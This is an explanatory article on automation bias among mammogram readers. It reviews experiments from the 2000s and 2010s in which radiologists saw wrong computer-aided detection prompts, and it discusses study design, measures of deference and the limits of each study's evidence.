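# Automation bias in expert radiologists: experiments with wrong AI suggestions

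## How a wrong suggestion is tested on a radiologist

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the lack of one, despite available evidence to the contrary. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s while studying pilots in flight simulators. Radiology has since become a good field for studying it because software has marked suspicious spots on medical images for about thirty years, the people who use it are highly trained, and the image that could reveal a wrong mark is on the screen the whole time.

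Since the early 2000s, researchers have shown radiologists images with wrong computer suggestions and recorded how often the radiologists followed them. The results vary a good deal, partly because of how the experiments were designed. Two studies that both report automation bias may have measured quite different things.

### What the reader decides and what the computer suggests

Many of these experiments use screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. The person who interprets them, called the reader, is usually a radiologist, though in the UK it can also be a trained radiographer or breast clinician. The reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests or have her wait until the next screening round. In a typical round, well under one woman in a hundred has cancer, so readers spend most of their time on normal images.

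A reader can miss a cancer or recall a healthy woman, and each error has its own measure. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. When readers recall more women, sensitivity tends to rise and specificity to fall.

Many readers also score how suspicious the mammogram looks, using the standard BI-RADS categories. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography FAQ* (2024) lists these as "Negative" (1), "Benign" (2), "Probably Benign" (3), "Suspicious" (4) and "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy" (5), with 6 for a cancer already proven by biopsy. Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete. In the College's *BI-RADS Summary Form* (2025), which covers mammography with a contrast agent, one version of category 0 leads to recall for more imaging, while category 1 leads to routine yearly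 mammography. The step from 3 to 4 matters most to the patient because it usually separates a follow-up image some months later from a biopsy.

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software, places marks called prompts on suspicious areas. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) explain in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that the designers meant these prompts only as alerts, leaving the reader to decide whether the spot looks like cancer. Newer software based on deep learning often goes further and gives a score for how likely cancer is, or proposes a BI-RADS category. Engineers specified which shapes and textures CAD should search for, whereas deep-learning systems learn the relevant features from large sets of example images, as Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*,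 a joint statement by five radiology societies.

A mammogram without marks is also a suggestion, because a reader who knows that the software marks most cancers will take it as a sign that cancer is less likely, and may examine the image less carefully. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automated advice reportedly influences readers most when the software calls a case normal.

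### Where the idea comes from

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues wrote in *Automation Bias* that people with this bias use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They studied pilots of "glass" cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial from this line of research. Pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the researchers programmed the alerting system to announce a false engine fire. They had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, but on a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be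 safer to leave the engine running.

The student experiment that followed is closer in design to a good radiology study. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes 80 undergraduates who did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed buttons when they passed points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the monitor missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

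Students with the monitor failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (about 41%), while students without it failed to respond to 0.18 of the same six (3%). Skitka used the term "omission error" for missing something because the system did not flag it. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. These were commission errors, in which a person acts on something the system wrongly flagged or stated.

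The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, so an average over the whole task would have hidden a thirteenfold rise in missed events. The students followed the monitor even though they underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%.

A second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students working alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, telling participants they must verify the monitor's directives, and showing the word "Verify" on the display made no difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not change omission errors.

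In radiology, an omission error is typically a cancer that the reader misses because the software did not mark it. A commission error is typically a recall of a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. Alberdi and colleagues connect omission errors to too much reliance (taking no action because the system signals that all is well) and commission errors to too much compliance (acting because it signals a problem), a distinction they take from the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer. The difference between the two errors is less clear when software assigns a category to every image. If the software gives a cancer category 2 and the reader adopts it, this is by definition a commission error because the reader has accepted a false statement, but the harm to the patient is the same as from an omission error.

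None of these definitions requires that the person be lazy, although the older literature often attributes the errors to "complacency". Alberdi and colleagues object to that word as a value judgement on the operator. They cite Wickens and Dixon, who argued that busy operators may knowingly rely on an unreliable aid to save attention for other tasks. In their own work on CAD in breast screening, Alberdi and colleagues found automation bias even among readers who said they distrusted the tool. Tests therefore need to record readers' decisions, which a questionnaire about trust cannot replace.

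### The reader study

The standard method is the reader study, in which several readers interpret the same images under different conditions, such as with and without the software. Researchers then compare the readers' answers with the truth, established by a biopsy or some years of follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants this kind of evidence before detection software goes on sale, and its guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), describes the usual design.

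Researchers almost always use an enriched test set, one with far more disease, or far more computer errors, than clinical practice has. Without enrichment, if five women in a thousand have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten, a researcher would need 40,000 mammograms to collect 20 missed cancers. The FDA warns that enrichment will probably alter how readers perform. It is hard to guess whether it makes automation bias look larger or smaller. A reader who meets a computer error every few images may learn to distrust the software within an hour, which would make the bias look smaller than it is. But a reader who knows that the set is full of cancers may take every mark the software makes more seriously than in the clinic.

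It also matters when the reader sees the software's output. In a read-first workflow, the reader judges the image before seeing the output, while in an AI-first workflow the output is available before the reader makes a judgement. The FDA recommends that studies use the software as it will be used in practice. If it is meant as a second look, readers can give an answer alone and a revised answer straight afterwards in the same session. If it is on screen throughout, they have to read without it in a separate session. Because readers remember striking images, the FDA asks for at least four weeks between sessions, called a washout period. It also asks researchers to randomise the order of readers, cases and conditions.

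A wrong suggestion can be a natural error, which a real product made by itself, or a planted error, which the researchers inserted on purpose, perhaps by moving a mark or changing a category. Natural errors are the mistakes that readers will meet in practice. But software tends to fail on particular images, often faint or unusual ones, and the researchers cannot choose which. With planted errors, they can randomly choose which images carry a wrong suggestion, or show the same image with a right suggestion to some readers and a wrong one to others. However, a false mark on plainly normal tissue may be easier to dismiss than anything a real product would produce, and a skilfully forged one may be harder to dismiss.

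### Three measures of deference

Researchers have used three main measures of how much a wrong suggestion affects a radiologist. An invented example shows how much their results can differ.

Suppose an AI system is right on 80 of 100 test images and wrong on the other 20. Reader A interprets all 100 alone, then interprets them again with the AI's suggestions after a washout period. On the 20 images that the AI gets wrong, A is right on 16 (80%) alone and 11 (55%) with the AI, a loss of 25 percentage points. Reader B follows the same procedure, and the table gives the number of correct answers for both.

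| | 80 images where the AI is right | 20 images where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A, alone | 72 (90%) | 16 (80%) |
| Reader A, with the AI | 76 (95%) | 11 (55%) |
| Reader B, alone | 72 (90%) | 11 (55%) |
| Reader B, with the AI | 76 (95%) | 11 (55%) |

The simplest measure compares a reader's accuracy when the AI is right with the same reader's accuracy when it is wrong. It takes little work because it needs no readings without the AI. In this example, both readers score 95% when the AI is right and 55% when it is wrong, but the 40-point gap overstates the effect of the wrong advice. B was right on 11 of the 20 difficult images both with and without the AI, so the wrong advice did not lower B's accuracy. Those images were hard for both B and the software. For A, 5 of the 40 points are the help that A got from right suggestions, 10 are the extra difficulty of the 20 images (A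 scored 80% on them when reading alone, against 90% on the others), and the remaining 25 are the loss that came with the wrong suggestions.

When the software's errors are natural, the images it gets wrong may also be harder for people, so the gap in readers' accuracy between right and wrong suggestions almost inevitably mixes the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the images. Planting errors at random removes the difference in difficulty, on average, but the gap still combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. Suppose readers score 95% with right suggestions and 80% with wrong ones, on equally difficult images. The 15-point gap comes entirely from wrong advice if they score 95% alone, and entirely from right advice if they score 80% alone. The gap does prove that the suggestions changed people's answers, but it can't show that anyone did worse than they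 would have without the software.

The second measure fills that gap by comparing accuracy with and without the AI on the cases the AI gets wrong. The difference is 25 points for A and zero for B. Skitka's experiment used the same comparison to get its 2.44 and 0.18 missed events. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* applied it to software that warns of dangerous drug orders. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without the software.

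The comparison gives a net loss, which can hide changes in both directions. A's fall from 16 to 11 might mean that five right answers became wrong, or that seven became wrong while two wrong answers became right, perhaps because A took a second look. The third measure, the rate of switching from a right to a wrong answer, distinguishes these cases. It requires two answers from the same reader on the same image, one without the AI and one with it. In the first case, A switches on 5 of the 16 images that A had judged correctly, or 31%; in the second, on 7 of 16, or 44%.

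Radiologists sometimes change their answers when they see an image twice, even without AI. If the suggestions had no effect and each changed answer were as likely to be an improvement as a mistake, five changes would all be for the worse about once in 32 tries, and at least seven of nine would be for the worse about once in 11. One reader and 20 images therefore provide little evidence, so serious studies use many readers and many cases.

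Blind deference means following a wrong suggestion on a case the reader would have judged correctly alone. Testing for it requires an unaided baseline, meaning readers' accuracy on the same images without any computer suggestion. Without that baseline, researchers cannot distinguish readers who deferred to the software from readers who found the image too hard. Even with a baseline, switching to a wrong answer can still be reasonable. If the system is right far more often than the reader, deferring to it will cause some errors but prevent more, and Bayesian probability can be used to work out how much she should defer.

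A study designed for a regulator does not have to show any of this. The FDA recommends a control arm without the software, so the baseline usually exists. But it mainly looks at whether readers do better overall, and the subgroups it suggests reporting separately are things like lesion type, lesion size and imaging hardware. Overall accuracy barely changed for Reader A, who lost 25 points on the images the AI got wrong but was right on 88 images in total without the AI and 87 with it.

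The best baselines come from a separate session, or from a separate group of readers who never see the software. The read-first workflow provides one that is easier to collect, the answer a reader gives just before the output appears. Manufacturers' rules for CAD also relied on this order for safety. A reader who had decided to recall a woman before seeing the prompts was not supposed to cancel the recall afterwards. If readers follow this rule, a missing prompt cannot make them dismiss a cancer they had already decided to recall. Alberdi and colleagues suggest how omission errors can still occur. A reader who expects prompts may search less thoroughly, or may see something borderline and wait for the software before deciding to recall. The "unaided" answer is then already worse than it would be without the software. If A's first look had slipped from 16 correct to 13 in this way, and the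 wrong suggestions had then reduced it to 11, a read-first study would have reported a loss of two cases when the real loss was five.

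## 2000 to 2004: mammogram readers and the cancers that computer prompts missed

In 2001 British researchers began testing R2 ImageChecker, a CAD product the FDA had approved three years earlier. The software analysed digitised copies of the four films in a screening examination, two views of each breast.

In an early evaluation, the software had a sensitivity of around 90% and placed an average of 2.06 prompts on each case. If five of 1,000 screened women have cancer, it would place about 2,000 prompts and correctly mark four or five cancers. Almost every prompt a reader sees in practice is therefore false.

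### A trial that found no average effect

Two people commonly read each mammogram in the British screening programme. The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme funded a trial to test whether a less qualified reader using CAD, such as a radiographer, could replace a radiologist as the second reader. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, report that 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians took part at five screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002.

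Each of the 50 readers judged 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without. Sixty of the women had cancer, and routine screening had found 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, and a panel of radiologists had concluded that the original readers missed them. The researchers randomised the order of the sessions for each reader and left at least a week between them, a shorter minimum than the four weeks the FDA now asks for.

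Readers had the films on a viewing screen and the prompts on a paper printout. The researchers told them how often prompts usually appear, showed them examples of inappropriate prompts, and asked them to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the printout. The researchers relied on readers to follow this order, since readers gave their answer only once, with the prompts in front of them. The choices were "recall", "discuss but probably recall", "discuss but probably no recall" and "no recall".

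The prompts made no measurable difference on average. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 76% to 80% both with and without them, and specificity was nearly identical. Taylor and colleagues then ran a second test with 120 cases designed to favour the software. Readers had previously missed all 44 cancers in this set, and the researchers preferentially chose ones that the software had marked. Thirty-five readers found 81% of these cancers with prompts and 78% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

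A zero average could mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that prompts helped on some cases and did harm on others. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used the trial data to examine cases where the same reader had given different answers with and without CAD, which happened about 28% of the time. Some of these changes surely came from the ordinary inconsistency of people who see an image twice. But when a reader had hesitated over a healthy woman's mammogram without CAD, the answer with CAD tended to move towards "no recall". The team found no such pattern for cancers, so CAD seemed to be reassuring readers about healthy women rather than helping them find cancer. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005)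 added that CAD tended to make easy cancers easier to detect and hard ones harder.

### Study 1: a trusted tool that had become worse

The team at City University in London wanted to know how likely a reader was to miss a cancer that the software had also missed. The trial contained only about 16 such cancers, too few for a good estimate, so the team assembled a new set of 60 cases from the software manufacturer's library. Thirty had cancer, and CAD had failed on 20 of them. On 11 of the 20 it had placed prompts only in the wrong areas ("incorrectly marked"), and on the other nine it had placed none ("unmarked"). These were natural errors, made by the same version of the software as in the trial.

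The researchers wanted the readers to treat the session as a continuation of the trial, so they disguised the increase in software failures. They kept the set at 60 cases, the same as each of the trial's three sets, and limited the cancers to 30 because the earlier sets had held up to 25. They also included 10 correctly marked cancers, close to the 11 to 13 in the earlier sets, so that readers would see the software succeed about as often as they were used to.

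Study 1 had 20 readers, made up of 12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician. All had been in the trial, and nobody told them that the software would do worse this time. Each saw the 60 cases once, with the prompts. Their average sensitivity was 52%, ranging from 27% to 70%. In the trial, readers using the same software had averaged 76%. For seven of the nine unmarked cancers, at least 18 of the 20 readers failed to recall the patient, and two of those cancers got no recalls.

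The team had not planned a comparison group, because it only wanted the probability of a human error given a computer error. Without one, the result could mean either that the software's failures had misled the readers or that these cancers were very hard to see, so the software had missed them too.

### Study 2: the same images without the software

To separate the two, the researchers showed the same 60 cases without CAD to 19 other readers (six radiologists, seven radiographers and six breast clinicians). Eleven had been in the trial, but none had been in Study 1. The 19 readers found 68% of the cancers, with individual scores from 50% to 87%. The lowest score was about the average for readers who used CAD.

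The table shows the share of correct decisions, grouped by what the software had done with each case. The readers in Study 2 did not know what the software had done.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Study 1, with CAD | Study 2, without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, incorrectly marked | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false prompts | 12 | 92% | 87% |
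| Healthy, unmarked | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap is on the cancers the software didn't mark, where readers without the software made the right decision more than twice as often as readers with it. Readers without it still recalled fewer than half of these cancers, so the difficulty of the images explains much of the low score in Study 1. Of the two cancers that nobody recalled in Study 1, six of the 19 readers in Study 2 recalled one and four recalled the other.

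Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. The researchers asked six of the most experienced readers from Study 2 to act as judges and look again at all 30, this time knowing the location and type of each cancer. Their estimates of how many colleagues would recall each case closely matched the results of Study 2 (a correlation of 0.84). For seven cancers, at least half of the judges thought that almost nobody would recall the woman. On five of these, two or more judges could not see the cancer even with a magnifying glass. The researchers kept one of the seven, which judges described as visible but difficult, and classed the other six as probably occult, meaning that mammography can't detect them. The software had left four of the six unmarked and marked the other two in the wrong place.

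Without these six, readers with CAD found 61% of the remaining cancers and readers without it found 73%. For cancers that CAD left unmarked, the rates were 33% with CAD and 54% without it. For cancers that it marked incorrectly, they were 55% and 67%. All three differences were statistically significant.

Only ten of the 20 readers in Study 1 returned a questionnaire comparing the new set with the old ones, and some of the ten had clearly not noticed what had changed. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Eight found the cases as easy as those in the trial, or easier. Five said the prompts were more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. They were probably right that there were fewer. The paper says the software left 27% of healthy cases unmarked, which is within the range of the trial, but its table lists 18 of 30, or 60%. Fewer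 false prompts may have made the software seem better to the readers even though it missed two out of three cancers.

### How far the comparison holds

The researchers designed Study 2 after seeing the results of Study 1, so they could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, as they say they would have preferred. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but Study 1 had twice as many radiologists. The materials also differed slightly. Readers marked suspicious features on a printed copy of the mammogram in Study 1 and on a blank diagram of the breasts in Study 2.

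The table gives a reason to worry about this, because readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, including the ten whose cancer the software had marked correctly. A missing prompt can't explain that row, and the correct prompts should have helped. Excluding the six occult cancers, the odds of recall (recalls divided by decisions not to recall) were about 2.1 times as high in Study 2 as in Study 1 for correctly marked cancers, 1.7 times for incorrectly marked ones and 2.4 times for unmarked ones. For healthy women, the odds were 1.7 times as high with false prompts and 2.1 times as high without prompts. These ratios are rough because they come from rounded percentages, but they are surprisingly close to each other. The results would look much like this if the Study 1 readers were simply more reluctant to recall anyone, with or without software.

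The number of cases is also small. Only five unmarked cancers remain after the occult cancers are excluded, and the paper's most striking result depends on them.

The trial provides a useful check because each reader judged every case both with and without CAD, in random order. According to the 2005 paper by Alberdi and colleagues, when the software had failed on a cancer, readers missed it 59.4% of the time with the prompts and 57.1% without them. That difference is well within chance, and far smaller than the gap between the two later studies. However, the trial had only four or five unmarked cancers, so most of these failures were prompts in the wrong place. Among healthy women whose mammograms had no prompts, wrong recalls fell from 15.5% without the software to 9.7% with it. This was the only type of case in the trial where the difference was significant. So there is good evidence that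 an absence of prompts made readers less likely to recall a woman, but it comes from healthy women, whom the readers were right not to recall.

Patient Care reported on an American experiment with 341 screening mammograms, run by a team that included the researcher Stephen Taplin. When CAD failed to mark a visible lesion, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without the software. Taplin concluded that "it is hard to ignore the technology".

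Alberdi and colleagues list several ways in which their experiment differed from a clinic. Half the women had cancer, and earlier research had found that radiologists judge images differently when disease is common. This makes it hard to apply the size of the effect to practice, though it can't explain the gap between the two studies, since both groups saw the same set. The rate of computer errors was also unrealistic. The readers knew the software as sensitive, and the researchers deliberately let them keep believing this. If the effect is real, Study 1 therefore measured what happens when a tool people have learned to trust becomes much worse without warning.

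### Experiments that varied the accuracy of the prompts

Zheng et al. (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, had already tested how the quality of the prompts affects readers. Seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms on a screen in five modes, so the same people could be compared across modes. One mode had no prompts. In the other four, the researchers set the software to mark either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image. The images came from 120 cases, 85 of them positive, and contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer).

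The seven radiologists did significantly better with the best prompts, which had 90% sensitivity and 0.5 false prompts per image, than with no prompts, but their performance fell as the prompts got worse. Extra false prompts hurt the detection of masses most, and marking a smaller share of abnormalities hurt the detection of microcalcifications most. With worse prompts, the radiologists also missed more abnormalities in unprompted areas. All seven showed the same trends.

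The best mode resembles the published performance of ImageChecker, which averaged 2.06 prompts per case, or about 0.5 for each of the four images. In the UK trial, though, the software missed about a quarter of the cancers, so its sensitivity was below 90%. This may be one reason why the benefit that Zheng et al. found did not appear in that trial.

Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, studied how well radiologists detect abnormalities that have no prompt. Radiologists found 43% to 60% of them when other areas carried prompts, compared with a sensitivity of 76% when they read without prompts. Raising the number of false prompts from 0.5 to 2 per image lowered detection in the unprompted areas further. They warn that with a poor system these losses might equal or exceed the gains in prompted areas.

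If the 76% figure covers all abnormalities, including the easier ones that the software would have marked, part of the drop comes from the remaining ones being harder to find. Difficulty is less likely to explain the effect of extra false prompts, because the researchers changed only the number of wrong marks elsewhere on the images, and detection in the unmarked areas still fell.

### Why a missing prompt might lead to a missed cancer

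Alberdi and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and thought both might be at work. In the first, the reader never sees the cancer. Experience has taught her that a mammogram without prompts is usually normal, so she pays less attention to it or stops searching too early. Skitka and other researchers on automation bias had explained omission errors in the same way, as a loss of vigilance.

In the second, the reader does see a suspicious but ambiguous feature. She checks the printout, finds no prompt there, and decides the feature is probably harmless. Her search was thorough, but the missing prompt changed her interpretation. She is using CAD as an aid to diagnosis, which its designers had not intended.

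Readers make both kinds of mistake without a computer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* points out that some missed cancers are errors of visual search, and others are abnormalities that a radiologist noticed and dismissed. Making readers search the whole image before they see the prompts should help if they are stopping their search early, but it does nothing for a reader who finds the cancer and then dismisses it because the computer did not mark it.

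Recall decisions alone can't separate the two, because the outcome is the same. But the City University researchers worked with ethnographers, who spent about a month watching readers use CAD in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. They observed readers treating the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall. They also saw prompts lead readers toward recall. One reader, unsure about a woman with dense breasts, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" and that she would now probably recall the woman. Readers also formed ideas about what the software would and wouldn't mark, and often said they had expected a particular prompt before dismissing it.

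By 2005 Alberdi and colleagues leaned towards the second mechanism. They still thought it plausible that readers paid less attention to unmarked cases, but had found no evidence of it in the trial or in their two studies. That is only weak evidence against it, because none of those experiments recorded where readers looked, as researchers later did with eye trackers. The finding that false prompts reduce detection elsewhere in the image fits either mechanism. Readers who check several false marks may have less time and patience for the rest of the film, or they may assume that software which marks so many harmless spots would have marked a real cancer.

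### Is it rational to rely on a missing prompt?

Alberdi and colleagues say it is not foolish for readers to treat the absence of prompts as evidence. Most mammograms carried prompts and most prompts were false, so a mammogram with none could be more informative than one with two. They cite Meyer's research, which suggests that failing to act because a warning stayed off is not always an error, since relying on the warning can be cost-effective.

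In the trial, the software placed no prompts on 21 of the 120 healthy cases (17.5%) and four or five of the 60 cancer cases (7% or 8%). Cases without prompts were therefore a little over twice as common among healthy women as among women with cancer, which by Bayes' rule cuts the odds of cancer by somewhat more than half. A reader who put the chance of cancer at 20% after studying the films should lower it to about 10% on seeing no prompts. This could reasonably change the decision on a borderline case, but it should not overrule a feature that clearly looks malignant.

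This calculation still overstates how reassuring a missing prompt is for subtle cancers, which matter most, because it assumes that the software's misses are unrelated to the reader's own difficulties. The two were closely related. Readers without CAD missed 14% of the cancers that the software marked correctly and 57% of those it failed to mark. When a cancer is faint enough to leave an experienced reader unsure, the software is also more likely to have missed it, so the absence of a prompt is weaker evidence than usual that the woman is healthy. A reader who gives every missing prompt the same weight will be right to do so for most healthy women but will trust it too much on subtle cancers.

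In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues suspected that it was psychologically impossible for readers to follow an instruction to ignore missing prompts altogether. They also suspected that the instruction was wrong in principle if a missing prompt carries information. They suggested giving readers a procedure for attaching roughly the right weight to a missing prompt.

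## 2005 to 2015: accurate readers and hard cancers, and CAD in routine use

The UK trial had found no average effect of CAD on its 50 readers, but the City University researchers suspected that it had helped some readers and hindered others. They kept working on the trial's data for almost a decade. Meanwhile, CAD became routine in the United States, where other researchers could compare mammograms that radiologists had read with and without it in ordinary practice.

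### Sorting cancers by difficulty and readers by skill

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) asked whether the effect of CAD depended on how hard the cancer was to detect and how skilled the reader was. The trial's readers had judged every case both with and without prompts, so the team could measure difficulty and skill from the unprompted readings.

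They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. A cancer that 10 of the 50 readers missed has a difficulty of 0.2. The average difficulty was 0.24, and 18 of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because every reader recalled the woman.

They measured skill with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A reader who recalls 80% of the women with cancer and wrongly recalls 20% of the healthy ones scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A perfect reader scores 1. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, whether she recalls a few or nearly all, so a reader can't earn a high score just by recalling more women. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

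The team then fitted two logistic regression models, one to the readings without prompts and one to the readings with them. Each model estimates the probability p that a reader of skill s will recall a cancer of difficulty d. It does this through the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a sum of terms in d and s

The sum could contain up to ten terms: a constant, the first three powers of difficulty and of skill (both converted to a log-odds scale), and three products of the two. A stepwise procedure added a term only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. Both final models kept a product of difficulty and skill, so a cancer's difficulty mattered more for some readers than for others.

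The estimated impact of CAD is the difference between the two predictions:

impact(d, s) = p with prompts − p without prompts

The models predict the largest gain from prompts for a reader of skill 0.51 and a cancer of difficulty 0.28, where the chance of recall rises from 66% without prompts to 75% with them. They predict the largest loss for a reader of skill 0.76 and a cancer of difficulty 0.5, where the chance of recall falls from 74% to 51%.

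As a check, the team also modelled the changed answers directly. They estimated the probability that a reader recalled a cancer only with CAD ("aided") and the probability that she recalled it only without CAD ("hindered"). Readings in which she was right both times cancel out, so the aided probability minus the hindered probability should equal the impact of CAD. This analysis showed the same pattern.

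### A small gain for most readers and a larger loss for six

The researchers used a plot of the estimated impact to choose where to divide the readers and the cancers. They called the six readers who scored 0.65 or more "highly discriminating" and the other 44 "less discriminating". They classed 45 cancers as easy, because fewer than half of the readers had missed them without CAD, and the other 15 as difficult. They then returned to the readers' actual decisions.

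| | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, without CAD | 89.8% recalled | 29.3% recalled |
| Their change with CAD | +1.6 points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8) | Not given |
| 6 highly discriminating readers, without CAD | 92.2% recalled | 40.4% recalled |
| Their change with CAD | Not given | −14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7) |
| Cancers the software marked correctly | 37 of 45 | 4 of 15 |

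The software marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, where readers most needed help. On the harder cancers, the six best readers' detection rate fell from 40% without CAD to about 26% with it, slightly below the other 44 readers' rate without CAD.

The trial's average seems to have hidden the loss mainly because it affected so few readings, and the gain because it was small, whereas Povyakalo and colleagues conclude that the two cancelled out. The 14.5-point loss applied to six readers and 15 cancers. That makes 90 readings, or 3% of the 3,000 readings of cancers in each condition, and about 13 fewer recalls. The 1.6-point gain applied to 1,980 readings, or about 32 more recalls. Together they would raise overall sensitivity by roughly 0.6 points, which a trial of that size could not distinguish from zero.

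### Is the loss real?

The researchers call their analysis exploratory. They used the data to select the terms in the models, and they set the cutoffs between groups after seeing where the estimated impact changed sign. Choosing cutoffs this way tends to exaggerate the difference between groups, and the confidence intervals don't account for the choice. The estimated loss also depends on very few readers. Only two of the 50 scored above 0.70, so the largest estimated loss, at a skill of 0.76, describes more or less one person.

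Regression to the mean is also a problem. The six readers got into the top group partly by doing well in the session without CAD. Some of that was probably luck, and lucky readers tend to do worse the next time, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this did not matter much because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity without CAD (p = 0.08).

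This defence is weak because a p-value of 0.08 from 50 readers is poor evidence that there is no correlation, especially when the formula for the skill score includes sensitivity. (The paper also prints the coefficient as positive and its t-value as negative, so one of the signs must be wrong.) In the table above, the six recalled 11 points more of the harder cancers without CAD than the other readers did. If that lead had been entirely luck, they would have lost about 11 points in the other session even if the prompts had no effect, and 11 is well within the interval of 3.4 to 25.7. Luck probably explains part of the reported loss, though it is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

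An earlier analysis by the same group, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), avoided most of this problem. It calculated skill and difficulty from both sessions together, so a lucky session without CAD could not by itself put someone in the top group. The group still estimated that the best 10% to 20% of readers made significantly more errors with CAD on cancers of medium difficulty. This is a better analysis, but it isn't a replication because it used the same readers from the same trial.

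The loss is also harder to attribute to automation bias because it concerned places that the software had marked correctly. The 2013 models also estimated losses among correctly marked cancers, the largest of which took the best reader's chance of recall from 71% to 28%. In the readers' actual decisions, however, the top group's change was not significant for correctly or incorrectly marked cancers taken separately. Readers who miss a cancer that the software has marked are not following wrong advice. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract very good readers. They also suggest that after many false prompts these readers may become less suspicious of a borderline spot when the software has marked it, which would be the opposite of deferring to the software.

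Some evidence from outside medicine supports the idea that skilled people are harmed more when software misses an error. The handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, cites an experiment by Galletta and colleagues (2005) with spelling and grammar checkers. When the checker failed to flag an error, people with better language skills were more likely to be harmed than people with weaker skills. A plausible reason is that weaker writers would have missed many of the same errors anyway.

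### What readers did with each spot

The 2008 analysis used paper records from the trial that nobody had yet entered into a database. Readers had drawn each suspicious area on a diagram of the mammogram and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers copied these marks for 59 of the 60 cancers (the forms for the other were no longer available), which came to 5,839 reports by the count in their handbook chapter. They traced the prompts, the readers' marks and the true location of the cancer onto transparent sheets to see which coincided.

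They set aside 14 cancers that every reader had recalled in both sessions. In the other 45, an expert radiologist had identified 82 signs of cancer. The software had correctly marked 48, marked one as the wrong type of abnormality, and left 33 unmarked.

When the software had correctly marked a sign (48 signs), readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate it as suspicious with CAD than without. When the software had missed the sign (34 signs), they were 3.7 points less likely. The one-sided 95% lower bound was barely above zero for the gain and 1.2 points for the loss. Here the two effects nearly cancelled. Their weighted average over all 82 signs is −0.4 points, which matches the change the researchers measured.

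This is probably the best evidence from the CAD period that a missing prompt causes omission errors. Each reader served as her own comparison, so neither the difficulty of the cancers nor the choice of readers can explain the difference. The effect is much smaller than the roughly 20-point gap in the 2004 experiments.

The data give limited evidence of how the errors happened. Readers were 4.7 points less likely to mark an unprompted sign at all, even with a low rating. This is consistent with a less careful search, but readers didn't need to mark a spot they had seen and dismissed, so a change in interpretation could produce the same result.

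Readers also followed false prompts. Among all prompted areas, the share that readers rated as suspicious rose by 4.9 percentage points for false prompts and 2.8 for true ones. According to AuntMinnieEurope's report on the conference presentation, readers who were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue without CAD were less likely to change their answers because of a wrong mark. If so, skill partly protected readers against commission errors, even though the best readers may have lost sensitivity overall.

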